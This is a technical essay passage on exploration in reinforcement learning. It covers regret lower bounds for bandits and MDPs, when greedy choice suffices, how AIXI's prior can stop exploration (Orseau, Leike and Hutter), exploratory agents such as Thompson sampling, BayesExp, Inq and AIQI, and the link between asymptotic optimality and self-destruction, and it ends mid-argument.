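Over a million pulls, that is roughly 680 tries of the worse arm, which lose about 68 units of reward. The number of tries grows logarithmically because the learner must balance the chance of wrongly dismissing an arm against the reward that mistake would lose. After 680 tries, an arm that paid 0.6 on average would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of averaging 0.5 or lower, and wrongly dismissing it would lose reward in proportion to the million pulls. A run ten times as long needs only about 113 more tries.

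The amount of exploration required depends heavily on how close the arms' payoffs are. The table gives the formula's values for a million pulls when the best arm pays 0.6.

| Worse arm pays | Evidence per pull | Tries needed | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.551 | 25 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.0204 | 677 | 68 |
| 0.59 | 0.00021 | 66,500 | 665 |

A nearly good arm costs more in total than a terrible one, because the learner needs so many more tries to rule it out.

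Lai and Robbins also described a rule that attains the bound. The learner keeps track of a leader, the arm with the highest average payoff among those it has tried often, and considers all the arms in turn. For each arm, it computes an upper confidence bound, the highest payoff that is still plausible given the results so far. It pulls the arm if this bound is at least as high as the leader's average, and otherwise pulls the leader. An arm's upper confidence bound rises slowly while the learner goes without pulling it, so every arm is eventually tried again.

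The bound is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as T grows without limit, so a uniformly good learner could try the worse arm fewer than 680 times in a particular run of a million pulls. Garivier and colleagues simulated posterior sampling on six arms with payoffs between 0.005 and 0.05. Its regret rose almost linearly at first and stayed well below the Lai-Robbins curve for as long as they could simulate. They also proved a bound for short runs. A learner that gives the best arm at least an equal share of its pulls on every problem must give each worse arm at least half an equal share for the first 1 / (8 × KL) pulls. With payoffs of 0.04 and 0.05, that period lasts about 110 pulls.

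### Why the worst case grows faster

The Lai-Robbins bound holds the environment fixed while the run gets longer. Another bound fixes the run length T and considers the environment that is hardest for the learner at that length. With K arms whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and T at least K, every learner has a regret of at least (1/20) × √(KT) in some environment. This bound is not asymptotic, and it applies even to learners that aren't uniformly good.

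For two arms and a million pulls, the worst-case bound is about 71, which is close to the 68 above only by coincidence. At a hundred million pulls, the worst-case bound is 707, while the Lai-Robbins figure for the arms with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 rises only to 90.

The two results don't conflict, because the hardest environment changes with the length of the run. In a run of a million pulls, two arms with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.501 are hard to handle because it takes about half a million pulls to get one unit of evidence about which is better, and always choosing the wrong one would lose 1,000 in expected reward. If the gap were much wider, the learner would find the better arm quickly, and if it were much narrower, a mistake would hardly matter. Over a longer run the hardest gap is smaller, but the learner can lose that amount on more pulls.

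A designer who knows roughly how far apart the options are can plan with the logarithmic figure. If the options could be arbitrarily close, the square-root figure is safer.

### When the learner has to travel for evidence

In a Markov decision process, a learner may also lose reward on the way to the evidence it needs. Suppose the mine yields 10 cubes a day. The cube machine can carry fuel for only one day's digging at a distant patch, so each visit takes three days, including a day's travel each way. The patch yields 27 cubes per visit on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Three days at the mine yield 30, so each visit loses 3 cubes on average. If the yields follow a bell curve, a visit gives 3² / (2 × 10²) = 0.045 units of evidence that the patch doesn't average 30. The machine therefore has to make about 22 ln T visits in T days. In a million days, that is about 307 visits and a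 loss of about 920 cubes. Travel affects both how much reward the machine loses per visit and how much the patch would have to yield to change its plans.

In 1997, Apostolos Burnetas and Michael Katehakis extended the Lai-Robbins bound to ergodic environments, in which every policy keeps returning to every state. A learner in such an environment therefore never has to plan how to reach a state. It only needs to try each action often enough when it gets there.

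The distant patch isn't like this, since the machine could stay at the mine forever. The environment is communicating, which means that the learner can get from any state to any other if it chooses to. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, found the bound for this wider class after the problem had been open for decades. They illustrate it with two loops of five states each, an inner one that pays 2 per step on average and an outer one that pays 1. A learner that stays on the inner loop would see exactly the same rewards if the outer loop paid 2.1. They call an environment like the second one a confusing model: it matches the true one wherever optimal play goes, but has different optimal policies. The minimum regret is K × ln T, where K is now a constant that measures how hard the environment is to learn:

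K = min over μ of [ sum over x of μ(x) × Δ(x) ]

Here x is a pair of a state and an action, μ(x) is the number of times the learner tries x per unit of ln T, and Δ(x) is the reward it gives up each time it does so. Under the exploration plan μ, the learner must enter and leave each state equally often and collect at least one unit of evidence per unit of ln T against every confusing model. With only one state, K reduces to the Lai-Robbins constant.

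Boone and Maillard also showed that a uniformly good learner has to visit every optimal part of the environment more than logarithmically often. If two distant loops are equally good, it can't ignore either one. They call this co-exploration, and it adds little regret because the learner is playing well on both loops.

Computing K exactly is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely. K can also jump when the environment changes only slightly, so even very accurate estimates can give a learner the wrong exploration plan. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, solved the second problem by smoothing the calculation. The resulting algorithm attains K × ln T, apart from terms that grow more slowly, in every communicating environment, so the bound is exact for large T. For tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps, *Towards instance-dependent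 regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) takes a step toward the same result with a simpler kind of algorithm.

Total regret also doesn't show when the losses occur. Many standard algorithms follow one policy until they have doubled their visits to some state-action pair. Late in a run, a pair may already have 1,000 visits, so a learner that switches to a worse policy to check it may have to make 1,000 more before it can switch back. *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) proves that under such rules, the expected loss after a late switch to a worse policy grows in proportion to the time that follows. Boone and Gaujal replaced doubling with a proportional increase that shrinks over time. The loss after a switch then grows only logarithmically, and the algorithms' guarantees on total regret remain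 mostly intact. The proof covers ergodic environments, and communicating ones if the learner knows in advance which transitions are possible.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have only just settled the worst-case limits for several major Markov decision process models with finitely many states and actions. An algorithm in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) achieves the best possible worst-case regret rate over an unlimited horizon, and its regret is nearly constant when the environment is deterministic. Hidden states make learning harder. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) studies a setting where no algorithm can keep its regret logarithmic, although one can get as close as its designer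 likes.

### Which learners the bounds apply to

These results apply to a learner that has to do well in every environment of a class, not to one that maximizes expected reward under a given prior. For example, the earlier agent with γ = 0.9, a uniform prior and a sure reward of 0.6 drops the new arm after one loss. If the new arm's success rate is actually 0.7, there is a 30% chance that the agent will drop it after the first pull and lose an average of 0.1 on every later pull. Its expected regret then grows by at least 0.03 per pull, so it isn't uniformly good, even though its choice is optimal for its prior and discount factor.

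The learner in the earlier example gives up 68 units of reward in an environment where the second arm is worse, to guard against doing badly in environments where it is better. An agent that thinks those other environments very unlikely, or that hardly values the distant future, has no reason to give up so much. If a learner explores less than the bound requires, an observer can conclude only that it isn't uniformly good over that class of environments.

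The minimum also depends on what counts as success. A learner might only have to name the best policy at the end of a trial, with no penalty for reward lost during it. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) gives the bound for this task, which depends on the permitted chance of error δ instead of the length of the run. By the same kind of bound, a learner that has to identify the better of two arms paying 0.5 and 0.6, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, needs about 2,560 pulls, split almost evenly. A learner that kept to the Lai-Robbins minimum would try the worse arm only about 385 times in the same number of pulls. Low-regret algorithms are therefore not the best choice for this kind of trial, because they avoid the arms that look bad.

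### When greedy choice is enough

A greedy learner always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, both give 0 otherwise, and the learner tries each once. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance that the better arm gives 0 and the worse one gives 1. The better arm's average then stays at 0 while the other's stays above 0, so the learner never returns to the better arm. Over a million pulls, this mistake alone reduces the total reward by about 20,000 on average.

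Greedy choice can work, however, if pulling one arm reveals something about the others. If the learner knows that two arms' payoffs add up to 1.1, finding out that one pays 0.5 shows that the other pays 0.6. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when greedy choice succeeds in problems with finitely many possible payoff patterns. It has logarithmic regret if learning the true payoff of any worse arm proves that the arm is worse. Otherwise there is a decoy, a possible payoff pattern in which one of the worse arms has the same payoff as it really does but is the best arm. The learner can get stuck on that arm forever, and its expected regret grows in proportion to T for some sets of initial data.

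Decoys are the reverse of the confusing environments in the Lai-Robbins proof. In that proof, a learner that pulls only the best arm can't rule out that a neglected arm is better, whereas a learner stuck on a decoy arm can't discover the neglected arm that really is better. When there are no decoys, almost any sensible algorithm succeeds, so the success of greedy choice suggests that the problem is easy. Slivkins and colleagues found decoys in almost all cases of several standard families, including those where payoffs are linear in an arm's features, though the chance of getting stuck can be very small.

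Varied situations can also supply the missing evidence. Suppose a patch's yield is a weighted sum of its depth and its color, with the same unknown weights everywhere, and the cube machine chooses between two new patches each day. Digging either one teaches it about the weights, and therefore about patches it passed over. Slivkins and colleagues proved that greedy choice succeeds in problems like this if the features of each option vary enough. It can fail if only one option has a certain feature and the learner wrongly believes that the feature is bad, because the learner will then never choose that option and discover the mistake. Greedy choice also usually fails when the learner knows only that similar patches have similar yields, since digging one patch then reveals little about distant ones.

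*Demystifying Online Clustering of Bandits* (2025) reports that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had already proved that, with two arms, a greedy learner has logarithmic regret under a condition of this kind. *Efficient Contextual Bandits with Uninformed Feedback Graphs* (2024) describes a test of the idea on a bidding task with two artificial datasets. Greedy choice did well on the varied dataset, but on the other its regret grew in proportion to time, and it did about as badly as never bidding.

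In some Markov decision processes, all the uncertainty comes from factors that the learner's actions don't affect. For example, a machine that decides each day how many cubes to sell may not know how prices will move, but it sees each day's price whatever it does and can work out what other choices would have earned. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that a learner can skip exploration in such problems and still have regret that grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Boone and Gaujal also identify environments that are easier to learn than ordinary bandits, because a uniformly good learner's regret can grow more slowly than ln T.

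Old records reduce the exploration a learner needs. If it already has 400 results from the arm with an average reward of 0.5, it needs to try that arm only about 280 more times in a million pulls, instead of 680. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) extends this to records from an environment that may have changed. These records help less as the possible change grows, and they don't help at all once the change could be as large as the gap between the options.

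## Choosing a prior that does not stop exploration too early

A learner that has to do well in every environment of a class must keep trying options that look worse. An agent that maximizes expected reward under its own prior doesn't have to, and it can stop exploring permanently even when a much better option is available. How soon it stops depends on its prior. AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, is the clearest case because its prior gives some probability to every computable environment and it plans without error, so if it misses something, the cause can't be a possibility it left out or a miscalculation.

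### How AIXI chooses its actions

AIXI's procedure has four steps.

1. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including the rewards each would pay.
2. It gives each environment a prior probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program for it, so simple environments start out more probable.
3. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation.
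4. It averages over all the environments, finds the plan with the highest expected discounted reward, and takes that plan's next action. The plan allows for everything AIXI would learn along the way.

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In this theory, choosing a language means choosing a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program.

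Step 4 already counts what AIXI would gain from learning, so AIXI explores without a novelty bonus and, as *From AGI to ASI* notes, stops once it is certain enough. No agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though other agents can earn more in particular environments.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that Bayes-optimal planning inherently includes a drive to reduce uncertainty. This is true only while the planner expects that reducing uncertainty will increase its reward, and AIXI can leave a great deal of uncertainty unresolved forever.

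### When one more try isn't worth it

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate this with a much smaller Bayesian agent. At every step it chooses between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action never giving a reward, 1/4 to its rewards starting at step 0, 1/12 to step 1, 1/24 to step 2, and so on. Its discount factor γ is 0.9. Values are scaled so that a reward of 0.5 at every step has a value of 0.5.

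Never trying the risky action is worth 0.5. Trying it once at step 0, and switching to the safe action if it fails, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the best plan includes some exploring.

Suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every start up to step 100, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5. The safe action gives the same reward in every case, so the agent learns nothing from taking it, its probabilities don't change, and it never tries the risky action again.

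A try loses 0.05 if the risky action doesn't give rewards yet and gains 0.5 if it does, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that the action gives rewards now is above 1/11. After a failed try at step k, the probability that the rewards start later is 1/(k + 3), so the agent gives up for good after a failure at step 9 or later. With γ = 0.99, the same calculation moves this cutoff to step 99. A larger γ delays the end of exploration, but no fixed γ below 1 prevents it.

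If the payments start at step 1,000, the agent will earn half of what it could from then on. The seller who settles on a worse price and the bandit player who drops a good arm fail in a similar way, but in this example the world also changes after the agent has stopped exploring.

### Why every Bayesian agent can stop too soon

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal over a class of environments if, in each of them, its value from the agent's current situation approaches that of the best policy from there. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap approach zero when averaged over time, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

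Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* (2010) and extended the result to any fixed prior. He returned to the subject in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a proof by contradiction.

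In one environment, staying put pays 0.5 at every step. Leaving brings a run of zeros that is longer the later the agent leaves, so leaving at step t is worth at most 1/t. Suppose the agent gives this environment a prior of 0.01 and leaves infinitely often. A Bayesian agent learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, so at some late departure it must expect a value close to zero. But the environment is deterministic and consistent with everything the agent has observed, so its probability is still at least 0.01, and staying is worth at least 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. An agent that maximizes expected value wouldn't leave for less, which contradicts the assumption that it leaves infinitely often. After some step, it must therefore never leave again.

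Another environment could be identical up to that step but afterwards give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action it has abandoned. The agent never sees the difference, so it keeps collecting 0.5 and falls 0.5 short of the best policy at every later step. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Which environment causes this failure depends on the agent's prior, because the prior determines when the agent stops exploring. The proof shows that such an environment always exists, but not that most environments are like this.

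### A limit on all deterministic agents

The difficulty isn't limited to Bayesian agents. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

Their proof also uses two environments that look alike to the agent. In the original environment, "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must come close to earning 0.5 here, so from some step on it can't choose "down" many times in a row. With γ = 0.99, 29 times in a row is too many, because that would reduce its value by more than a quarter.

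The altered environment is the same except that, after that step, the agent gets a reward of 1 for the 29th consecutive "down" and for every further "down" in the same run. Choosing "down" every time is therefore worth 0.99²⁸, or about 0.75. The policy never makes such a run, so it never discovers the reward. It gets at most 0.5, which is always at least 1/4 below the best value. Kim and Lee (2026) state in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that, for any ε below 1/4, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is guaranteed to end up within ε of the best value in every computable environment.

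To stay optimal, a policy must eventually stop making long excursions, and the world can then change without the agent noticing. No deterministic, computable policy can achieve even weak asymptotic optimality, because for any such policy there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action the policy would not choose and 0 for the one it would. Lattimore and Hutter point out that such an environment is about as complex as the agent, so this matters mainly if the world is adversarial.

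The 1/4 result holds only for deterministic agents. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent that explores at random and reaches the stronger standard when it discounts by a constant factor, although no computer could run it.

### Priors that prevent exploration from the start

Orseau's theorem allows for an agent that explores sensibly for a long time before it stops. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs two priors under which AIXI may never explore at all. Both priors are universal, meaning that they give every computable environment a probability above zero. They differ from a standard prior only in the choice of programming language.

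**The indifference prior** applies to an agent that has two actions and cares about a fixed number of steps, say 100. In the altered language, every program begins with 100 extra bits, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, the environment reacts as if the agent had taken the other action. The agent considers both values of each bit equally likely, and earlier results don't help it predict later bits. All policies therefore have exactly the same expected value, and what the agent does depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Information is worthless to this agent because no result would make one action look better than another.

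This prior is easy to recognize as strange. It makes the program for every ordinary environment 100 bits longer, and it stops working if the agent's lifetime increases while the language stays the same.

**The dogmatic prior** keeps the agent following a policy the designer chose, such as "always dig the mine". Suppose the cube machine's rewards run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 50 cubes a day. The mine yields 10 cubes a day, a reward of 0.2, while a nearby patch would yield 50, a reward of 1.

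The construction uses a small number ε, here 0.1, and two components. One is an ordinary universal mixture, the average of all computable environments under a standard prior. The other is a punishing world that copies this mixture exactly while the machine digs the mine, but gives no reward after the machine first does anything else. The prior gives weight 0.5 to the punishing world and ε/2 = 0.05 to the ordinary mixture. These weights may sum to less than 1, and only their ratio of ten to one affects the machine's choices. The machine therefore assigns the punishing world a probability of 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91.

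| | Punishing world | Ordinary mixture | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's probability | 0.909 | 0.091 | |
| Keep digging the mine | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do anything else | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.091 |

Leaving the mine is worth at most 4.5 cubes a day and staying is worth 10, so the machine stays. It then observes another day at the mine. Both components gave that observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their ratio at ten to one. Because the machine never leaves, it never tests its belief in the punishing world, and after 10,000 days it still gives that world a probability of 0.91.

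The machine can abandon the policy only if it comes to expect so little from the mine that it has little to lose by leaving. Leike and Hutter prove that it stays with the policy as long as the ordinary mixture predicts a value above ε, which a designer can make as small as desired. With ε = 0.001, the machine would stay at any mine that yielded more than a twentieth of a cube a day on this scale.

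Like a prior of exactly zero, the dogmatic prior prevents exploration, but it rules nothing out. The machine gives the rich patch some probability and would learn about it quickly if it went there.

### What is left of optimality

Any computable policy can replace "always dig the mine", so AIXI with a suitable prior can imitate any computable policy as closely as one likes. In a bandit, a dogmatic prior can keep it on any arm with a positive average reward. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can make AIXI get only a third of the bits right, whereas random guessing would get half. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this last failure, because the threat of later punishment does not affect its choices.

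These results undermine claims theorists have made for AIXI. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if the test uses a different one. Under some universal priors, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

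The other claim is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. When two policies first choose different actions, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after one action and 0 forever after the other, so neither policy can do at least as well as the other in every environment. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the chosen language.

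### Why experience doesn't correct the prior

An agent that only predicts is much less sensitive to its prior. Solomonoff induction, which AIXI uses to form its beliefs, predicts each next symbol of a sequence. For a deterministic computable sequence, its number of mistakes is limited by the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. Changing the programming language changes that length by at most a constant. By Leike and Hutter's measure, the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 adds about four bits to an ordinary program, so a predictor would make at most a handful of extra mistakes.

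A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of its own actions. The cube machine learns to predict the mine's yield as accurately as anyone could, but its beliefs about the patch remain exactly what its prior made them. *From AGI to ASI* notes that researchers often consider the choice of universal Turing machine irrelevant in the limit, though it may matter in practice. The choice is irrelevant in the limit for prediction, but Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee is possible for action, however long the agent lives.

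### Where the prior stops mattering

Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent always learns to act as well as possible in Markov decision processes with finitely many states, if some policy can get from any state to any other. The agent's prior must include only such environments, and its effective horizon must grow without limit as it gets older. Hutter calls these environments ergodic, but the work on regret uses the word more narrowly, for environments in which every policy keeps returning to every state.

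In an ergodic environment, the agent can explore everything to a given level of confidence in a fixed number of steps. If that takes 1,000 steps, exploring can reduce the agent's value by about a tenth when it looks 10,000 steps ahead, but only by about a thousandth when it looks a million steps ahead. As the horizon grows, this loss becomes negligible compared with any lasting improvement, so no prior can make the agent avoid exploring forever.

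Leike points out that with a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in an ergodic environment. Such an environment always leaves the agent a way back from a bad state, but the way back can take 1,000 steps without reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of a reward now, so the prospect of those steps deters the agent almost as much as eternal punishment would. The agent returns to the same states again and again without ever trying the action it expects to lead to the bad state.

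A growing horizon does not solve the problem in general, either. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that gives step k a weight of 1 / (k(k + 1)), so at step t, half of the remaining weight falls on step 2t and later. In the class of all computable environments, no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal for such an agent. To find out whether a long effort leads to more reward, the agent would repeatedly have to spend a sizable share of its life on such an effort.

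### Defect or correct behavior

One reading of these results is that AIXI is defective, because a designer wants reward in the actual world and no amount of experience will fix the agent's failure to collect it. Leike and Hutter attribute this failure to discounting, which makes the agent start exploiting while it still relies heavily on its prior. The agent then explores too little to correct the prior's biases. On this reading, it needs an additional reason to explore, such as the random sampling of environments that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends, although extra exploration can be disastrous in a dangerous world.

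The opposite view is that the agent acts correctly, given its beliefs. In the example with the risky action, the agent that failed at step 100 believes another try has about a 1% chance of gaining 0.5 and about a 99% chance of losing 0.05. A person with the same beliefs and impatience would stop too. Cohen and colleagues, who are concerned about exploration that destroys the agent, call AIXI's decision to stop "reasonable behavior".

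Asymptotic optimality is also a questionable standard for judging a Bayes-optimal agent. An agent that falls into a permanent trap meets the standard, because no policy could do better from inside the trap. The standard ignores performance over any finite period, so an agent could waste its first million years and still meet it.

Both readings are defensible because they judge different things. The planning is correct in both examples, and the frozen belief works the same way in both. But someone could reasonably hold the beliefs of the step-100 agent, while nobody has any evidence for a world that punishes leaving the mine. Anyone who calls the behavior a defect must therefore be criticizing the prior. The online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* includes the question of why designers shouldn't simply aim for Bayes-optimality. The reply is that knowing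 an agent is Bayes-optimal tells designers little about how much it will explore, since "it all depends on its prior" and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior.

### How a designer could notice

A designer might first try to inspect the prior directly. Leike and Hutter discuss requiring that the agent's programming language be easy to translate to and from a standard one. This would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes. It is much weaker against the dogmatic prior, which makes ordinary programs only about four bits longer and is itself quick to describe for a simple policy like "always dig the mine". The requirement also leaves open which language should be the standard. Markus Müller tried to settle that in 2010 by looking for a natural weighting of languages based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable weighting exists.

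It is hard to tell from the agent's results whether its prior stopped exploration too early, because the dogmatic machine earns a steady reward and predicts accurately, just as a machine that had found the best site would. The useful evidence is about actions the agent doesn't take, and the theory suggests several ways to get it.

A designer who can read the agent's probabilities can look for confident beliefs about untried actions that haven't changed in a long time. The designer would notice the dogmatic machine's 0.91 and the step-100 agent's 1/103. The second belief may be sound, but the designer can compare it with a record of similar cases. If the risky action had started giving rewards by now in 15% of comparable environments, the agent's prior would be too pessimistic, because one more try is worthwhile at any probability above 1/11.

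A designer who can't inspect the agent's probabilities can vary the payoffs in a simulation. If the mine's yield falls step by step from 10 cubes a day to 5, a machine with moderate beliefs about the patch should at some point explore it. The dogmatic machine won't, because it expects at most 4.5 cubes a day elsewhere. As another check, the designer can run the same agent with several priors they find equally plausible. If the amount of exploration varies widely between them, the agent's behavior depends more on the prior than on the evidence.

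The most direct test is to override the agent's choice once, somewhere safe. In the punishing world, the agent can never receive a positive reward after leaving the mine, so a single cube from the patch would reduce the probability it assigns to that world from 0.91 to zero, and it would explore normally from then on.

That test also helps with inferring an agent's goals. A comment in another online discussion, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, notes an ambiguity between an agent's prior and its utility function. The agent multiplies the two, so giving a possible world ten times the probability affects its choices in the same way as caring ten times as much about what happens there. A machine that stays at the mine because it expects punishment for leaving therefore behaves the same as one that simply dislikes leaving. After one forced day at the patch, the machine that expected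 punishment would stay and collect 50 cubes a day, while the one that dislikes leaving would go back to the mine.

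## Adding exploration, and the danger it brings

A Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring once it expects another try to lose more than it gains, and it may never start again. To build an agent that eventually acts as well as possible in every computable environment, a designer therefore has to add exploration that the agent's own beliefs don't justify.

Leike explains that the agent must explore infinitely often, because the world could change after any final attempt. It must also be able to keep exploring for a whole effective horizon, the period over which future rewards still count noticeably, because a reward may come only at the end of a long effort. An agent that does this on a fixed schedule keeps giving up reward to explore. If it explores at random instead, the chance of exploring can fall towards zero without the agent ever stopping. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at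 step t explores about 14 times in its first million steps, and it will always explore again.

### Four ways to add exploration

The earlier example of choosing between a safe action that pays 0.5 and a risky one that may start paying 1 at some unknown step shows how each remedy works. After the risky action fails to pay at step 100, the Bayes-optimal agent assigns a probability of 1/103 to it paying later and never tries it again.

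Thompson sampling can supply the missing exploration by drawing one world at a time from the posterior and acting as if it were the true one. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) has the agent keep each draw for one effective horizon, so the environment needn't be divided into episodes. Long after the failure at step 100, about one draw in 103 is a world where the payments have already started, and the agent then takes the risky action. The safe action teaches it nothing, so this chance doesn't shrink while it waits. If the payments did start at step 1,000, the agent will find them.

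An agent called BayesExp uses information gain to decide when to explore. At every step it calculates how much it could expect to learn over the next effective horizon. If that exceeds a threshold, which falls towards zero over time, it follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step. Long after step 100, trying the risky action again would yield about 0.08 bits on average, so BayesExp will try it once the threshold is low enough. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration by John Aslanides, presents BayesExp as a way to explore enough without cruder methods such as acting at random.

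Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, also explores to gain information, but it uses the expected gain to set the probability of exploring. It considers "expeditions" of every length m, each being the plan expected to teach it most in m steps. At each step, the chance of following a given expedition is proportional to its expected information gain, up to a limit of 1 / (m² × (m + 1)). In the tests in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, the constant of proportionality was 1, so a one-step expedition with an expected gain of 0.08 bits would have a chance of about 8%. Inq decides afresh at every step whether to continue an expedition.

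AIQI, the agent in Kim and Lee's 2026 paper, has no model of the world to be curious about. It predicts the discounted reward that will follow each action, given how it behaves, and picks the action with the highest prediction. With a fixed probability τ, it acts at random instead. If τ is 0.02 and there are two actions, it takes the one it doesn't prefer on 1% of steps. It would see the new payments about 100 steps after they began. If they never began, it would lose an average of 0.005 per step forever.

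Random exploration that fades over time is less reliable. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent exploring with probability 1/t at step t can miss something visible only at rare moments. If an opportunity arises only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected number of times the agent explores at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 over its whole life.

### What the guarantees are worth

| Agent | What it attains | Main condition |
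|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | The expected gap between its value and the best possible value goes to zero (optimality in mean) | The prior includes the true environment |
| BayesExp | The gap goes to zero when averaged over time (weak optimality) | The effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Inq | The gap itself goes to zero with probability 1 (strong optimality) | The effective horizon stays bounded |
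| AIQI | The gap eventually stays within a chosen ε | The agent's possible predictors include the correct one for its own rewards |

Optimality in mean allows an agent to make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as they become less and less probable, and Thompson sampling does make them. If the payments in the example never start, the agent still keeps sampling worlds where they do, and each time it follows that world's policy for a whole effective horizon. At γ = 0.9, a horizon that covers 99% of the discounted weight is 44 steps, so each mistake means 44 steps without reward. Leike and colleagues use a similar environment to prove that their version of Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. They leave open whether it is weakly optimal, although Cohen and colleagues list it as weakly optimal.

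Inq avoids these long losses because it can abandon an expedition at any step. Its guarantee holds because its prior has finite entropy, so the total information it can expect to gain is finite. If its chance of exploring stayed above some fixed level, it would expect to gain infinite information, so that chance must go to zero. The chance depends on expected information gain, so the expected gain from every expedition must go to zero too. By then Inq can accurately predict the results of any course of action within its horizon, and it picks the best one.

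These guarantees hold only in the limit, and getting close to it can take extremely long. Inq follows a given ten-step expedition with a probability of at most 1/1,100 per step, so its chance of completing all ten steps is less than one in 10³⁰. AIQI has a similar problem. To come within 0.1 of the best value at γ = 0.99, Kim and Lee's theorem requires τ to be at most 0.0001. At τ = 0.0001, in the earlier environment that gives reward only for the 29th consecutive "down", random exploration alone would produce such a run about once in 10¹²⁵ attempts.

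The guarantee also means giving up reward that a Bayes-optimal agent would have collected. Suppose one arm always pays 0.95, and one of 100 other arms pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 always pulls the 0.95 arm, which loses 5 units over 100 pulls compared with always pulling the best arm. In an example by Leike and colleagues, Thompson sampling tries about half the other arms before finding the best one, which loses about 50 units even if a single pull is enough to rule out each arm. Without discounting, Thompson sampling needs about 1,000 pulls to catch up.

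No computer can run these agents on the class of all computable environments, but approximations work in small worlds. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* compares three of them on grids with a single reward dispenser. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, but Thompson sampling did worse than the other two on a 20 × 20 grid. This was probably because it often drew worlds with the dispenser beyond its short planning horizon, and then moved at random.

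### Why the guarantee leads to destruction

Those grids contained nothing that could harm the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter asked what happens to an asymptotically optimal agent in a world that contains such dangers.

Their theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: no course of action brings rewards that stay close to the maximum from some point on. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of its effective horizon. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then any given event, including the agent's own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about.

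Suppose the cube machine passes an old tunnel every day, and each trip inside has a 1% chance of causing a collapse that destroys the machine.

1. Suppose the machine enters the tunnel only a finite number of times, say 12.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical until the 13th trip and pays the maximum reward forever after it. This world is computable if the first one is, so the guarantee has to cover it.
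3. The machine never makes a 13th trip, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and acts the same way in both.
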